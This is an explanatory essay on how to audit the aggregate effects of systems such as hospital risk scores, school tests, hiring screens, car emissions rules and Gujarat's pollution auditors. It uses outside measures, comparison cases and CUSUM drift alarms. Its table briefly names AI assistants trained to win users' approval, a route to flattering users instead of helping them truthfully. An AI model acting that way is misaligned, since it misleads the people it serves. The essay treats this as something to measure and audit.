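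Another simulation shows that individual choices can be a poor guide to a group's result. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) compared groups of nine agents whose instructions all contained the same number with groups in which each agent was given a different number. Agents using one model, Sol, chose option A 160 times out of 216 with common numbers and 158 times with different ones. But the groups completed an average of 5.12 out of eight jobs with common numbers and 7.25 with different ones. The choices were distributed differently between groups in the two conditions.

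### From simulation to deployment

Paliskara and colleagues gave both arrangements the same scenarios, so they can attribute differences in results to having one agent or several. They also tested a remedy by telling the clinic's separate agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish booking before ending a call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, which was higher than the single agent's rate without those instructions, so separate agents do not have to do worse.

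The simulations can't show how often such failures happen in real use, because the researchers designed the scenarios so that users' requests would conflict, and many real requests don't. Real users might also notice a stalled job and step in. A single agent for everyone isn't always a realistic alternative, since rival companies booking the same venue would probably not share one that knew all their plans.

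To measure the effect in deployment, an auditor would need both the agents' conversations and records of the shared resource, such as the clinic's calendar. In one patient's conversation, the auditor might see an agent politely accept a later appointment, but would need the calendar to check whether a less urgent patient had taken the earlier one.

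## How to build an audit of aggregate effects

An auditor who checks a clinic's calendar as well as its agents' conversations has already decided what the clinic is for and which record would show it. The audits of schools, hospitals and feeds depended on similar decisions, and together they suggest a procedure with seven steps:

1. Record the purpose.
2. Choose an outside measure.
3. Choose the level of analysis.
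4. Set a comparison case.
5. Examine distributions and displaced costs.
6. Repeat the measurement over time.
7. Fix in advance what result will lead to action.

The table applies the main terms to eight systems. It leaves out the EU's platform audits, which are audits themselves.

| System | Written objective | Purpose | Outside measure | Comparison case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
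| Hospital risk score | Predict next year's spending | Get extra care to the sickest patients | Chronic conditions, blood tests | Simulated swaps, retrained versions | Illness is only a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit |
| School tests | Raise scores on the state's test | Pupils learn the subject | A second test, such as NAEP | Gains on the second test over the same years | The two tests may cover different content |
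| Emergency departments | Deal with patients within four hours | Prompt care that leaves patients better off | Deaths | A curve fitted to waits the target didn't affect | Doctors may have hurried patients who looked healthier |
| Medicare Advantage | Report only diagnoses that medical records support | Match payments to members' expected costs | Spending before joining, demographic scores | The same members in traditional Medicare | Direct evidence on selection covers about a quarter of members |
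| Hiring screen | Recommend people who resemble current staff, within a limit on group differences | A fairer chance at each job | Recommendation rates by position, rejections by person | The highest group's rate, independent decisions | Most applicants' race is unknown |
| Pricing software | Raise the client's profit | Rivalry that keeps prices down | Margins, rents, vacancies | Sellers without the software or without rivals | Researchers couldn't inspect the software |
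| Social media feeds | Increase engagement | Show people posts they value | Stated preferences, feelings about opponents | Chronological or reordered feeds | Small experiments miss the reactions of creators and friends |
| AI assistants | Win users' approval | Truthful, useful help | Other people's judgements, users' later choices | An earlier model, a neutral one or no AI | Serious cases are rare and hard to count |

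Some of these weaknesses exist because nobody collected the necessary data at the start, so the best time to plan an audit is before the system goes into use.

### Purpose and outside measure

A usable statement of purpose specifies who should benefit and how. "Prompt care" is too vague for an emergency department. A better statement is "Patients who need urgent treatment, including those still in ambulances, come to less harm because they get it sooner." From this, the auditor knows to look at deaths and at the queue of ambulances outside.

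The auditor should write down the system's purpose before seeing any results, and note whether it comes from a statute, a contract or somewhere else. Otherwise, each side can choose a purpose that makes the results support its case. A state whose own test scores have risen faster than its NAEP scores can say that it never meant to teach what NAEP tests. It may be right, but a curriculum document from before the results would be much better evidence than a statement made afterwards. If a system has several purposes, the auditor should measure each one, since a feed can please its users and still make them more hostile to their opponents.

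The algebra of Goodhart's law shows what an outside measure has to do. The target measure was M = V + e, the thing people value plus an error. Let the outside measure, on the same scale, be O = V + u, where u is its own error. The gap between them is

M − O = e − u

V drops out, so if u is stable on average, a growing gap means the target measure is rising for reasons unrelated to the purpose.

Any error that the two measures share also cancels out of the gap between them. If gaming adds 10 points to the target measure and the same gaming adds 6 points to the outside measure, the gap is only 4 points. OpenAI's A/B test of its GPT-4o update had this problem. A good outside measure therefore uses a different method from the target measure, and ideally different people collect it. Using two outside measures with different flaws is better still.

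Without an outside measure, an audit can only confirm that the target measure went up. An outside measure can become less useful once managers' ratings depend on it, as may happen with corridor care in English hospitals from April 2027. Auditors can prepare for this by keeping in reserve another measure that nobody is rewarded for improving.

### Level of analysis

Auditors should measure outcomes at the level where the harm would occur. An unfair hiring rule affects applicants for a particular position, so the auditor should compare groups within positions. Repeated rejection affects a person, so the auditor should follow each person's applications. High prices affect everyone who buys in a market, so the auditor should measure prices across that market. Analysis at too high a level can miss failures that cancel out in the average, and analysis of single firms alone can miss harm caused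 by how firms interact.

Dividing the data into more subgroups means running more tests, which produces more false alarms. The auditor should list the main subgroups in advance and treat effects found in any others as leads for the next audit.

Decisions made in stages need particular care. Suppose a selection process has three stages, and women pass each one at 90 percent of the rate men do. Each stage meets the four-fifths rule, but women's overall selection rate is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of men's, which fails it.

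### Following decisions past the model in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, helps employers find staff among registered job seekers. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns it into keywords and filters. The analyst searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns, and sends a shortlist to the employer, who makes the final choice. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined all seven stages of this process, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

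Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An audit that looked only at these totals would have missed the problem in the shortlists.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
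| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were also matched with vacancies whose minimum pay was €1,147 lower on average. A gap of this kind appeared within 15 of 20 sectors, so the choice of sector can't fully explain it.

The audit could not establish what caused these differences. It had no data on candidates' skills or experience, and the agency kept no record of the keywords and filters that analysts used. TalentClue did not disclose its matching method, even to the agency. A log of each search and its results would help separate the possible causes. The auditor would examine the filters and the platform if women were missing from the results, or the analysts' choices if women appeared in the results but not on the shortlist.

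The reassuring totals are weak evidence too, because the agency does not systematically track what happens after it sends a shortlist. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell notes that this could reflect exclusion or a limit in the dataset. Because the group is completely absent from nearly half a million records, the cause looks more like an age limit or a data-cleaning rule than many separate decisions, but either would need an explanation.

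Some groups were too small for firm conclusions. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted in only 3.51 percent of 285 cases, or about ten times. At the men's rate of 11.89 percent, they would have been shortlisted about 34 times. Because one person can be paired with many vacancies, the 285 cases may come from far fewer people, which would make the result less certain than a test on 285 separate people.

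The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18 to 9 percent. Galdón-Clavell warns that the narrowing may not mean the process became fairer. A fall in the overall rate shrinks a gap measured in points, but it can't explain all of the narrowing. If the two groups were about equal in size, women's rate rose from roughly 69 to 87 percent of men's. If that ratio had stayed at 69 percent, the gap in 2022 would have been about 3.2 points. A change in the mix of candidates or vacancies could explain the rest.

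### Comparison case

Suppose an employment office adopts new software, and the share of its clients who find work within six months rises from 40 to 46 percent. Over the same period, the share at similar offices without the software rises from 41 to 48 percent. The office gained 6 points and the others gained 7, so the best estimate is that the software lowered the share by 1 point. Without a comparison, an auditor would have credited the software with a 6-point improvement.

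The right comparison depends on the decision the audit should inform. Comparing the current system with no system at all is often hardest, because people have already adapted to the current one.

An institution can make the audit much easier by introducing a system in some offices before others, in random order. It can also run the old system in the background and record what it would have decided. This costs little and shows which decisions changed, but it can't show whether people ended up better off, because only one of the two decisions takes effect. The auditor should compare whole markets or communities when the people or firms in a study affect one another, as sellers do.

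### Distributions and displaced costs

An average can improve because an institution has moved its worst cases out of the count. Schools have done this by placing weak pupils in special education, and hospitals by holding patients in ambulances. The auditor should therefore list the ways people can leave the measured group and count those who do.

Suppose a hospital cuts the average wait inside its emergency department by 30 minutes for 100 patients, which saves 3,000 minutes. It does so partly by making 20 patients wait an extra two hours in ambulances, which adds 2,400 minutes. The net saving is 600 minutes, a fifth of the reported one. That figure doesn't account for the emergency calls the ambulances couldn't answer while they waited.

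The distribution of results also matters within the measured group. Results just above and below a threshold can show who received extra attention, and the worst results can show who was worse off as a result. The auditor should also check whether harm is spread thinly across many people or falls repeatedly on the same ones, because the remedies differ. An audit that skips these checks may approve a system that helps most people a little by harming a few of them badly.

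### Detecting drift with a running total

A single audit can find a gap but can't show whether it is growing. Repeated audits can, although each year's increase may be too small to cause concern. One way to catch slow growth is to keep a running total of the gap above a tolerated level:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + G(t) − k)

Here G(t) is the gap between the target measure and the outside measure in year t, and k is the tolerance. The total S starts at zero, and the auditor raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level, h. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", and factories use it to detect machines that are slowly going out of adjustment.

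Suppose k is 0.05, h is 0.3, and the gaps over four years are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25.

| Year | Gap | Gap minus tolerance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The alarm comes in year four, although no single year's gap reached 0.3. The formula keeps the total at or above zero because a run of good years could otherwise make it negative, which would delay the alarm when drift began.

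The tolerance, k, determines what the alarm means. With the same settings, a constant gap of 0.10 would add 0.05 a year and raise the alarm in year six, although nothing had drifted. An auditor looking for drift should therefore measure the gap for a few years and set k slightly above its usual level. An alarm set this way does not test whether the usual level is acceptable.

MedPAC's estimates for Medicare Advantage show how this could work with real data. Excess payments from coding were 2 percent in 2016 and 2017, then 4, 4, 5 and 7 percent in the next four years. With a tolerance of 3 and an alarm level of 5, the running total would have been 1, 2, 4 and 8 from 2018 to 2021, so the 2021 figure would have triggered the alarm. The excess from coding peaked later, at 10 percent in 2022 and 2023. But these settings benefit from hindsight, and the data arrive late. In 2026, the most recent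 year without projected figures was 2023. With the same three-year delay, the alarm for 2021 would have come in 2024.

### False alarms, delay and small samples

Measurement error can set off the alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose the true gap is zero, but each year's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The table gives approximate long-run averages for k = 0.05 and two alarm levels.

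| Alarm level h | Time between false alarms, one school | False alarms per year, 200 schools | Delay if the true gap rises to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 120 years | 1.7 | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 930 years | 0.2 | 10 years |

A higher alarm level prevents most false alarms but lets real drift continue longer. The choice of level should depend on which mistake does more harm. One or two false alarms a year among 200 schools are acceptable for finding a problem four years earlier if an alarm only leads to a closer look at a school's results, but not if it leads to a penalty.

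Mistakes in setting the tolerance matter too. If the usual gap is actually 0.05, not zero, a tolerance of 0.05 leaves no margin, and a school with no drift would have a false alarm about once every 17 years.

Small samples make the audit harder. If the gap varies between pupils with a standard deviation of 0.7, the average for 49 pupils has a standard error of 0.7 / √49 = 0.10. Halving that error requires 196 pupils. A small school will never have that many in one year group, so the auditor can combine several years or several schools. Combining years delays the detection of a problem, and combining schools can hide a problem in one of them.

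More data will not remove an error that repeats. For example, a difference in content between two tests can keep adding to the gap, so the running total can rise without any gaming. When the alarm goes off, the auditor still has to find the cause.

### Deciding in advance what leads to action

The audit plan should specify the tolerance, the alarm level, the smallest sample the auditor will accept, and who has to respond by when. If nobody settles these points beforehand, the people responsible for the system can look at any gap and decide it is tolerable.

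An alarm might lead first to a check of the data, then to an investigation of the cause, and to a change in the system only if the investigation confirms the problem. Imposing a fine as soon as the alarm goes off would give institutions a strong reason to game the outside measure. After a correction, the auditor should reset the running total to zero, since the old excess would otherwise keep the alarm on.

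### The EU's monitor of car emissions

The European Union already monitors the gap between an official measure and real use across a whole market. Carmakers must keep the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of their new cars, as measured in a laboratory test, below a target. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have carried devices that record their fuel use and distance travelled. Manufacturers collect the readings remotely or at dealerships, and inspectors collect them at periodic technical inspections, according to the European Environment Agency's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans*. The agency reports that the latest dataset covers 9.0 million cars and 0.9 million vans.

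In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) calculated how much emissions on the road exceeded the official figures. The result for plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 comes from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

| Year of registration | Petrol | Diesel | Plug-in hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
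| 2021 | 17.8% | 17.5% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18.2% | 18.5% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19.4% | 18.5% | 401% |
| 2024 | – | – | about 500% |

Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap because they can run on a battery or on fuel, and the official figure depends on an assumption about how often drivers use each. Regulators call the assumed electric share the utility factor, U:

official emissions = U × emissions on battery + (1 − U) × emissions on engine

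Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 grams per kilometre on its engine. If regulators assume it covers 80 percent of its distance on the battery, its official figure is 30 grams. If its owner drives only 30 percent of the distance on the battery, it emits 105 grams, or 250 percent more, even though the laboratory measured both modes correctly.

The percentage can exaggerate how quickly the gap is growing. According to T&E, plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 138 grams on the road and 28 in the test, while those registered in 2024 emitted 145 and 24. The difference rose 10 percent, from 110 to 121 grams. Most of the jump in the percentage came from the fall in the official figure. That fall is a sign of drift, since emissions fell in the test while rising on the road, but the difference in grams is a better guide to the harm.

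Díaz and colleagues estimate that, across the whole market, the average official emissions of new cars fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, while their average on-road emissions fell by 15 percent. Without zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16 percent and on-road emissions by only 1 percent.

Early results from the monitor show how a small sample can mislead. The European Commission first put the gap for petrol cars registered in 2021 at 23.7 percent, as CarExpert's *The green tech thats more than three times dirtier* reports. According to EU Monitor, that estimate used data on only 5.0 percent of those cars. With data on 39 percent of them, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 17.8 percent. Anyone who compared the Commission's first figure with the 19.4 percent for 2023 would have concluded that the gap was shrinking.

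The same problem affects the newest cars in each dataset. For 2023, the data cover 13 percent of cars with ordinary engines, and expensive models may be overrepresented because they are more likely to send data remotely. Weighting the results to match registrations lowered the gap for these cars from 22.5 to 19.2 percent. The sample for 2021 was much larger, and the same adjustment changed the result by less than a percentage point.

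### What the law does about the gap

So far, a large gap between official and real-world emissions has no automatic consequence for a carmaker. A plug-in hybrid that emits 145 grams still counts as 24 towards its maker's target, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. A company that misses the target on official figures pays €95 for each gram over it, multiplied by the number of new cars (LeRaffl, 2026, *Good on Paper*).

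Authorities also check whether cars in use still match their certificates, and must have the certificates corrected if they don't. This is a compliance check. It uses the same method that produced the official emissions figure, so a plug-in hybrid can pass it while emitting six times that figure on the road.

The law does prepare for a stronger response. Its current text (European Union, 2025) requires the Commission to report on the gap every year. By 31 December 2026, the Commission must also assess whether it is feasible to use on-road data to adjust each manufacturer's average emissions from 2030, and propose a method for doing so.

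A simple version would penalise only growth in the gap. Suppose a manufacturer has an official average of 90 grams and a target of 95, and its gap has grown from 20 to 32 percent. Its adjusted average would be 90 × 1.32 / 1.20 = 99 grams. That is 4 grams above its target, so at €95 per gram it would owe €380 per car.

This would turn the outside measure into a target, but fuel use is harder to game than most measures. A manufacturer could improve it by selling more efficient cars or persuading owners to charge their batteries, and both would serve the purpose. The main risk is that manufacturers collect many of the readings themselves, but these could be checked against inspectors' readings of the same cars.

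Plug-in hybrids were due for an earlier correction, a lower utility factor that was to apply from 29 November 2026. The Dutch research institute TNO (2025) had expected the new factors to reduce the gap from around 300 to about 200 percent in 2027. Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that, the day before the lower factor was due to apply, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 factors until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. The Commission said this would give manufacturers time to invest in better models, according to Fakti's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*. The German carmakers' association welcomed the proposal, while T&E opposes cancelling the correction. LeRaffl reports that a committee will vote on the delay on 8 December.

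From 2030 the Commission would regularly update the factors with data from the road, which would be better than a single correction. But the proposal would still delay the remedy, even though monitoring had shown the gap widening every year. Committing to a response in advance makes a delay visible and forces officials to justify it, but it can't prevent them from changing the rules.

### Performance-audit standards

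Public auditors don't need a new profession to carry out this procedure, since INTOSAI's principles already cover the choice of criteria and the search for causes. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office's Yellow Book sets the standards for government audits. It builds a finding from four elements, which fit the steps closely:

| Element | Meaning | In an audit of aggregate effects |
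|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What should happen | The recorded purpose and the tolerated gap |
| Condition | What is happening | The outside measure, at the chosen level |
| Cause | Why the two differ | Evidence about gaming, design or data |
| Effect | What difference it makes | The result set against the comparison case, including displaced costs |

Under the Yellow Book, auditors should develop these elements as far as the audit's objectives require. The Barcelona audit had criteria and a condition but could not establish a cause. It could still report the disparities, and it also recommended that the agency record analysts' searches, which would help a later audit explain the disparities.

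The standards are less specific about drift. Performance audits are usually separate projects with some follow-up, whereas detecting drift requires repeating the same measurement every year. Institutions can do this themselves, as the European Environment Agency does for cars. The auditor can then check the data and the method, and investigate when the running total reaches the alarm level.

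## Who decides the purpose and who pays the auditor

The procedure begins with a written purpose, but the people who run, fund and use a system may not agree on one. A clinic's founders may have wanted to treat the poor, while its managers now want to balance the budget and its staff want manageable hours. Reddy points out in *Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does* that averaging such goals could produce an aim that nobody in the organisation holds. An auditor who picks one of the goals instead can determine the verdict before measuring anything.

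### Stafford Beer's dictum

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves), tried to avoid the problem by ignoring what people claim about a system. In a 1979 book, he wrote that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Quality Digest quotes his view that "a good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions".

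Observers can attribute different purposes to the same actions. Beer once waited a long time for a car company to move spare parts between its repair shops. He guessed that the company wanted to limit the money it had tied up in stock, but to him as a customer, the company was a system for not supplying spare parts.

The main objection comes from the blogger Alexander, in *Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. If Beer is right that a system's purpose is what it does, then a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients exists to cure two-thirds of them, and New York's buses exist to emit carbon dioxide. No system could then fail at its purpose. This is a serious problem for auditors, who measure the gap between a system's purpose and its effects, because the gap is always zero if they define the purpose as the effects.

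The best available defence of the dictum is Reddy's, which limits it to results that come from an organisation's incentives. For example, a civil service may be slow because it rewards caution, and could become faster by rewarding something else. Reddy argues that in cases like this, the results are a better guide to the organisation's purpose than its leaders' stated goals. The limit excludes hospitals' failure to cure some patients, which happens because cancer is hard to cure.

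In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* ("the purpose of a system is what it does"), Alexander replies that it would be clearer to say that the civil service's purpose is rapid change and that its incentives prevent it. He also warns that people tend to pick the effect they like least and call it the purpose. Someone who blames high house prices on owners protecting their investments may overlook neighbours who want a quiet suburb and environmentalists who want to save open land.

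Alexander is right about the word "purpose", but Reddy's version raises the useful question of whether the same organisation would get different results with different incentives. Answering it requires a comparison case, so the dictum can't replace an audit. nelhage (2025) distinguishes between using the dictum as advice to study what a system does and using it to infer what its designers secretly want. Auditors need only the advice. Hidden intent becomes more plausible when operators have known about a harmful effect for years and could easily have stopped it, but showing this requires evidence about the operators as well as the effect.

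### Three places to find a purpose

An auditor can look for a system's purpose in its founding documents, the operator's current aims or the views of the people affected, rather than infer it from the results.

| Source | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Founding documents | Their writers did not know the results | They may be vague, out of date or silent about outsiders |
| The operator's current aims | They take account of present conditions | The operator can adjust them to fit the results |
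| The people affected | They know about harms that officials overlook | They may disagree, and those who speak up may not be typical |

For Medicare Advantage, the choice of purpose changes the audit's conclusion even if everyone accepts MedPAC's projection that the $615 billion in payments for 2026 will be 14 percent more than traditional Medicare would spend.

The founding rule, rates at 95 percent of traditional spending, was meant to save taxpayers money. Traditional spending on today's members would be about $539 billion, so by that rule the excess is

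615 − 0.95 × 539 ≈ $103 billion

and the programme fails badly. Later policymakers also wanted to bring private plans to more areas. With more than half of eligible people in such plans, the programme has plausibly achieved that, and the extra 14 percent looks like the price. The people affected are divided, because members receive extra benefits while people in traditional Medicare only pay higher premiums.

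An auditor of a public programme should normally base the main verdict on its founding documents and any formal amendments, because legislators have to change those openly. For Medicare Advantage, that means reporting that the programme failed to save money and explaining that later policies dropped the original rule. The people affected are the best guide to which harms to measure. They include people who never use the system, such as someone waiting for an ambulance that is queueing outside a hospital with another patient on board. If using another source for the programme's purpose would reverse the verdict, the auditor should report that too.

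### What public auditors may not question

Government auditors have less freedom to choose. The *National Audit Act 1983* lets Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who leads the National Audit Office, examine how economically, efficiently and effectively public bodies use their resources. But it does not entitle him to question "the merits of the policy objectives". Queensland in Australia has a similar rule, meant to keep its auditor out of political debate.

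The rule still allows uncomfortable findings. The Comptroller decides which examinations to carry out and when, and whether and how to report the results, according to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016). In its 2026 report on emergency departments, the office could show how far hospitals had fallen short of the four-hour target and estimate how many patients had waited over 24 hours. The office can report both figures without questioning the government's aims, and they help Parliament judge whether the government is meeting those aims.

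What an auditor can examine depends on what counts as a policy objective. If the objective is to deal with 95 percent of patients within four hours, the auditor can report whether hospitals do so and at what cost. If the objective is prompt care that leaves patients better off, the four-hour target is only a means, and the auditor can examine whether it works, including any effects on deaths, corridor care and ambulance queues. An auditor who wants to do this should therefore find a passage in which the government states the broader purpose.

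The limit prevents some conclusions. If a government scheme to help people buy homes succeeds but raises rents, the auditor can report the higher rents as a cost, but can't conclude that the government should have helped tenants instead. Members of Parliament, researchers and tenants' groups have to make that argument, and they can use the auditor's figures.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

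A clear purpose is not much use if the auditor has a reason to please the organisation under audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases.

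The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

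The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks happened, but the visits were unannounced.
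- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
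| Dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings in that range in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audit reports, compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of dust readings were within the limit, but 59 percent of back-checks were above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement can't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

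About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was also lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

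The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in over 70 percent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent when it was less than 1.5 times. An auditor who judged the reform by the compliance rate would have missed most of its benefit.

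Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might have started to collude with the engineers who checked them.

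### How much of this carries over to audits of effects

Two honest auditors may reach different estimates of the same aggregate effect, whereas two honest engineers who test the same pipe a few days apart should get similar readings. When researchers at Humana changed how MedPAC's method treats members without earlier records, their estimate of favourable selection fell by up to 40 percent. Neither estimate proves the other false in the way that a second test of the pipe could expose a false reading.

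Random assignment and central payment should still help, because an auditor whom the client can't dismiss has less reason to choose flattering assumptions. Large platforms in the EU choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Back-checks can also test the facts that go into an estimate, such as waiting times or fuel readings. But a bonus for matching a second opinion would be a mistake, because auditors would earn the most by giving the conventional answer, even when they had good evidence against it.

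Comparing an auditor's estimates with those of a second team can still reveal bias over many audits. Suppose two honest teams' estimates of the same effect typically differ by 3 percentage points, in either direction. If an auditor's estimate is 2 points more favorable to the client than the second team's in one audit, the difference could easily be chance. If the auditor's estimates are 2 points more favorable on average across 25 audits, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of that average is 3 / √25 = 0.6 points. This check requires unbiased second teams and enough audits. The first round of EU platform audits had only 19, spread across several firms, so the check would take years there.

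Central payment is also harder to arrange when the government runs the system under audit. In Gujarat, the regulator wanted accurate readings from private plants. A ministry that pays for an audit of its own programme is like a plant that pays its own auditor, so someone else, such as Parliament, has to choose and pay the auditor.

Honest reports reduced pollution because a regulator could punish the worst plants. They would achieve less under a law like New York City's on hiring software, which sets no minimum impact ratio.

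### Organisations that learn to be auditable

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argues in the paper *The Audit Explosion* and the book *The Audit Society* that auditing changes the organisations it is supposed to check. Better incentives for auditors don't address this concern. According to LSE's summary of his argument, governments moved from running things directly to supervising them through regulators and organisations' internal controls. Organisations then adopted numerical performance measures to make themselves "auditable", and those measures began to shape how people worked.

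A social worker, for example, might spend an hour documenting a visit because an inspector will read the file but never meet the family. The result is a better file and an hour less help for the family. Unlike ordinary gaming, this involves no cheating by anyone.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) shows how an audit can produce a satisfactory document without achieving its purpose. The study examined how American crime laboratories test programs that estimate how strongly a DNA sample links a person to a crime. By March 2025, forensic laboratories had used one such program, STRmix, in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide. Laboratories must test the software themselves before using it in casework, and a 2020 standard sets out what the tests should cover.

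Jin and colleagues read five published test reports and judged that all five could count as compliant with a standard that was supposed to make laboratories find out where the software fails and restrict its use accordingly. But the reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. Under some of the standard's requirements, laboratories only had to "consider" or "address" a factor, which they could do with little or no testing. At least one federal court has nevertheless counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results as evidence. Five reports are too few to show how common the problem is, and the researchers did not test whether the software itself was accurate.

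Power's argument is hard to test as a general claim because he did not define audit by what auditors do, so financial, medical and quality audits all count. These can affect staff very differently. An auditor who uses existing death records creates almost no work for a hospital's staff, while one who demands a new form for every patient takes time from care. Power's concern is therefore a good reason to prefer outside measures that already exist or that the auditor collects.

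### Rotating and undisclosed measures

Even an outside measure that takes no staff time can become a target once the auditor publishes it and managers start to worry about the result. The auditor could respond by changing the measure. Suppose an auditor has ten good measures of a school's purpose and uses two of them each year. The school gains 10 points of reputation for each measure that looks good. Gaming one measure takes 3 points of effort, and a real improvement that raises all ten takes 12.

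| | Net gain from gaming two measures | Net gain from real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| School knows which two the auditor will use | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| Auditor draws two at random afterwards | 4 − 6 = −2 | 20 − 12 = 8 |

In the second row, each gamed measure has only a 2 in 10 chance of being drawn, so gaming two of them gains 4 points on average, and real improvement becomes the better choice. The example assumes that a trick that raises one measure doesn't raise the others. If all ten were multiple-choice tests, coaching could raise them together, and the draw would do little to discourage gaming.

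Rotating the measures makes drift harder to detect, because a running total needs the same measure every year. The auditor can spend more to collect all ten measures each year and withhold most of the results, or keep one measure fixed and rotate the rest. Audit items hidden in ordinary school tests follow the same idea.

If an auditor keeps a measure secret, schools can't object to its flaws, and the public can't check whether the auditor chose it after seeing the results. In Gujarat, auditors knew what the engineers would measure, how they would measure it and how likely a visit was, but not which readings the engineers would repeat. Because only the choice of readings was secret, the method could still be challenged. Other auditors should copy this approach where they can.

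If the measure has to stay secret for a while, the auditor can deposit a sealed copy of the plan with a court or another independent body, then publish it with the results. A secret measure can justify a closer look at an institution, but it should not lead directly to a fine, because people should be able to know the rules they could be fined under.

### Access to data and money

None of these designs work if the auditor can't get the data, and recent audits of hiring show how much access depends on the system owner's goodwill. For the two studies published in 2026, pymetrics handed over its records voluntarily, while the platform in Barcelona kept its matching method secret. The five DNA reports left out details that outsiders would need to check their claims.

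A legal right to data solves the problem only if auditors use it. The EU's platform auditors have this right, but the large accounting firms among them still gave no opinion on the algorithms. Lawmakers could require auditors to publish a list of the data they asked for, the data they received and the tests they ran, so that readers could see whether an auditor had ever asked for the algorithm's records.

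Who funds an audit matters most when the funder can influence the method or stop publication. A study by an interested party with an open method, like Humana's, is still more useful than a report with a secret method, whoever paid for it. Public money has risks too, since a government can stop funding an outside measure. NAEP's long-term tests have no new results due until 2033, so they can't give early warning of a problem that begins now.

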